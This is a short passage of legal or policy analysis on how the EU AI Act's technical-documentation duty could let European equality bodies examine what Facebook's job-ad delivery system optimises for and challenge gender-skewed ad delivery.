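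The AI Act's modest duty to document a system's objectives could make those objectives easier to challenge. Once the high-risk rules apply, public bodies that enforce discrimination law will be able to request a system's technical documentation. If Facebook's delivery of job adverts counts as high-risk, the Dutch and French equality bodies could obtain a written statement of what the system is designed to optimise for, and ask whether that aim justifies showing a job mostly to men. American applicants would generally have to sue before they could seek the same information.
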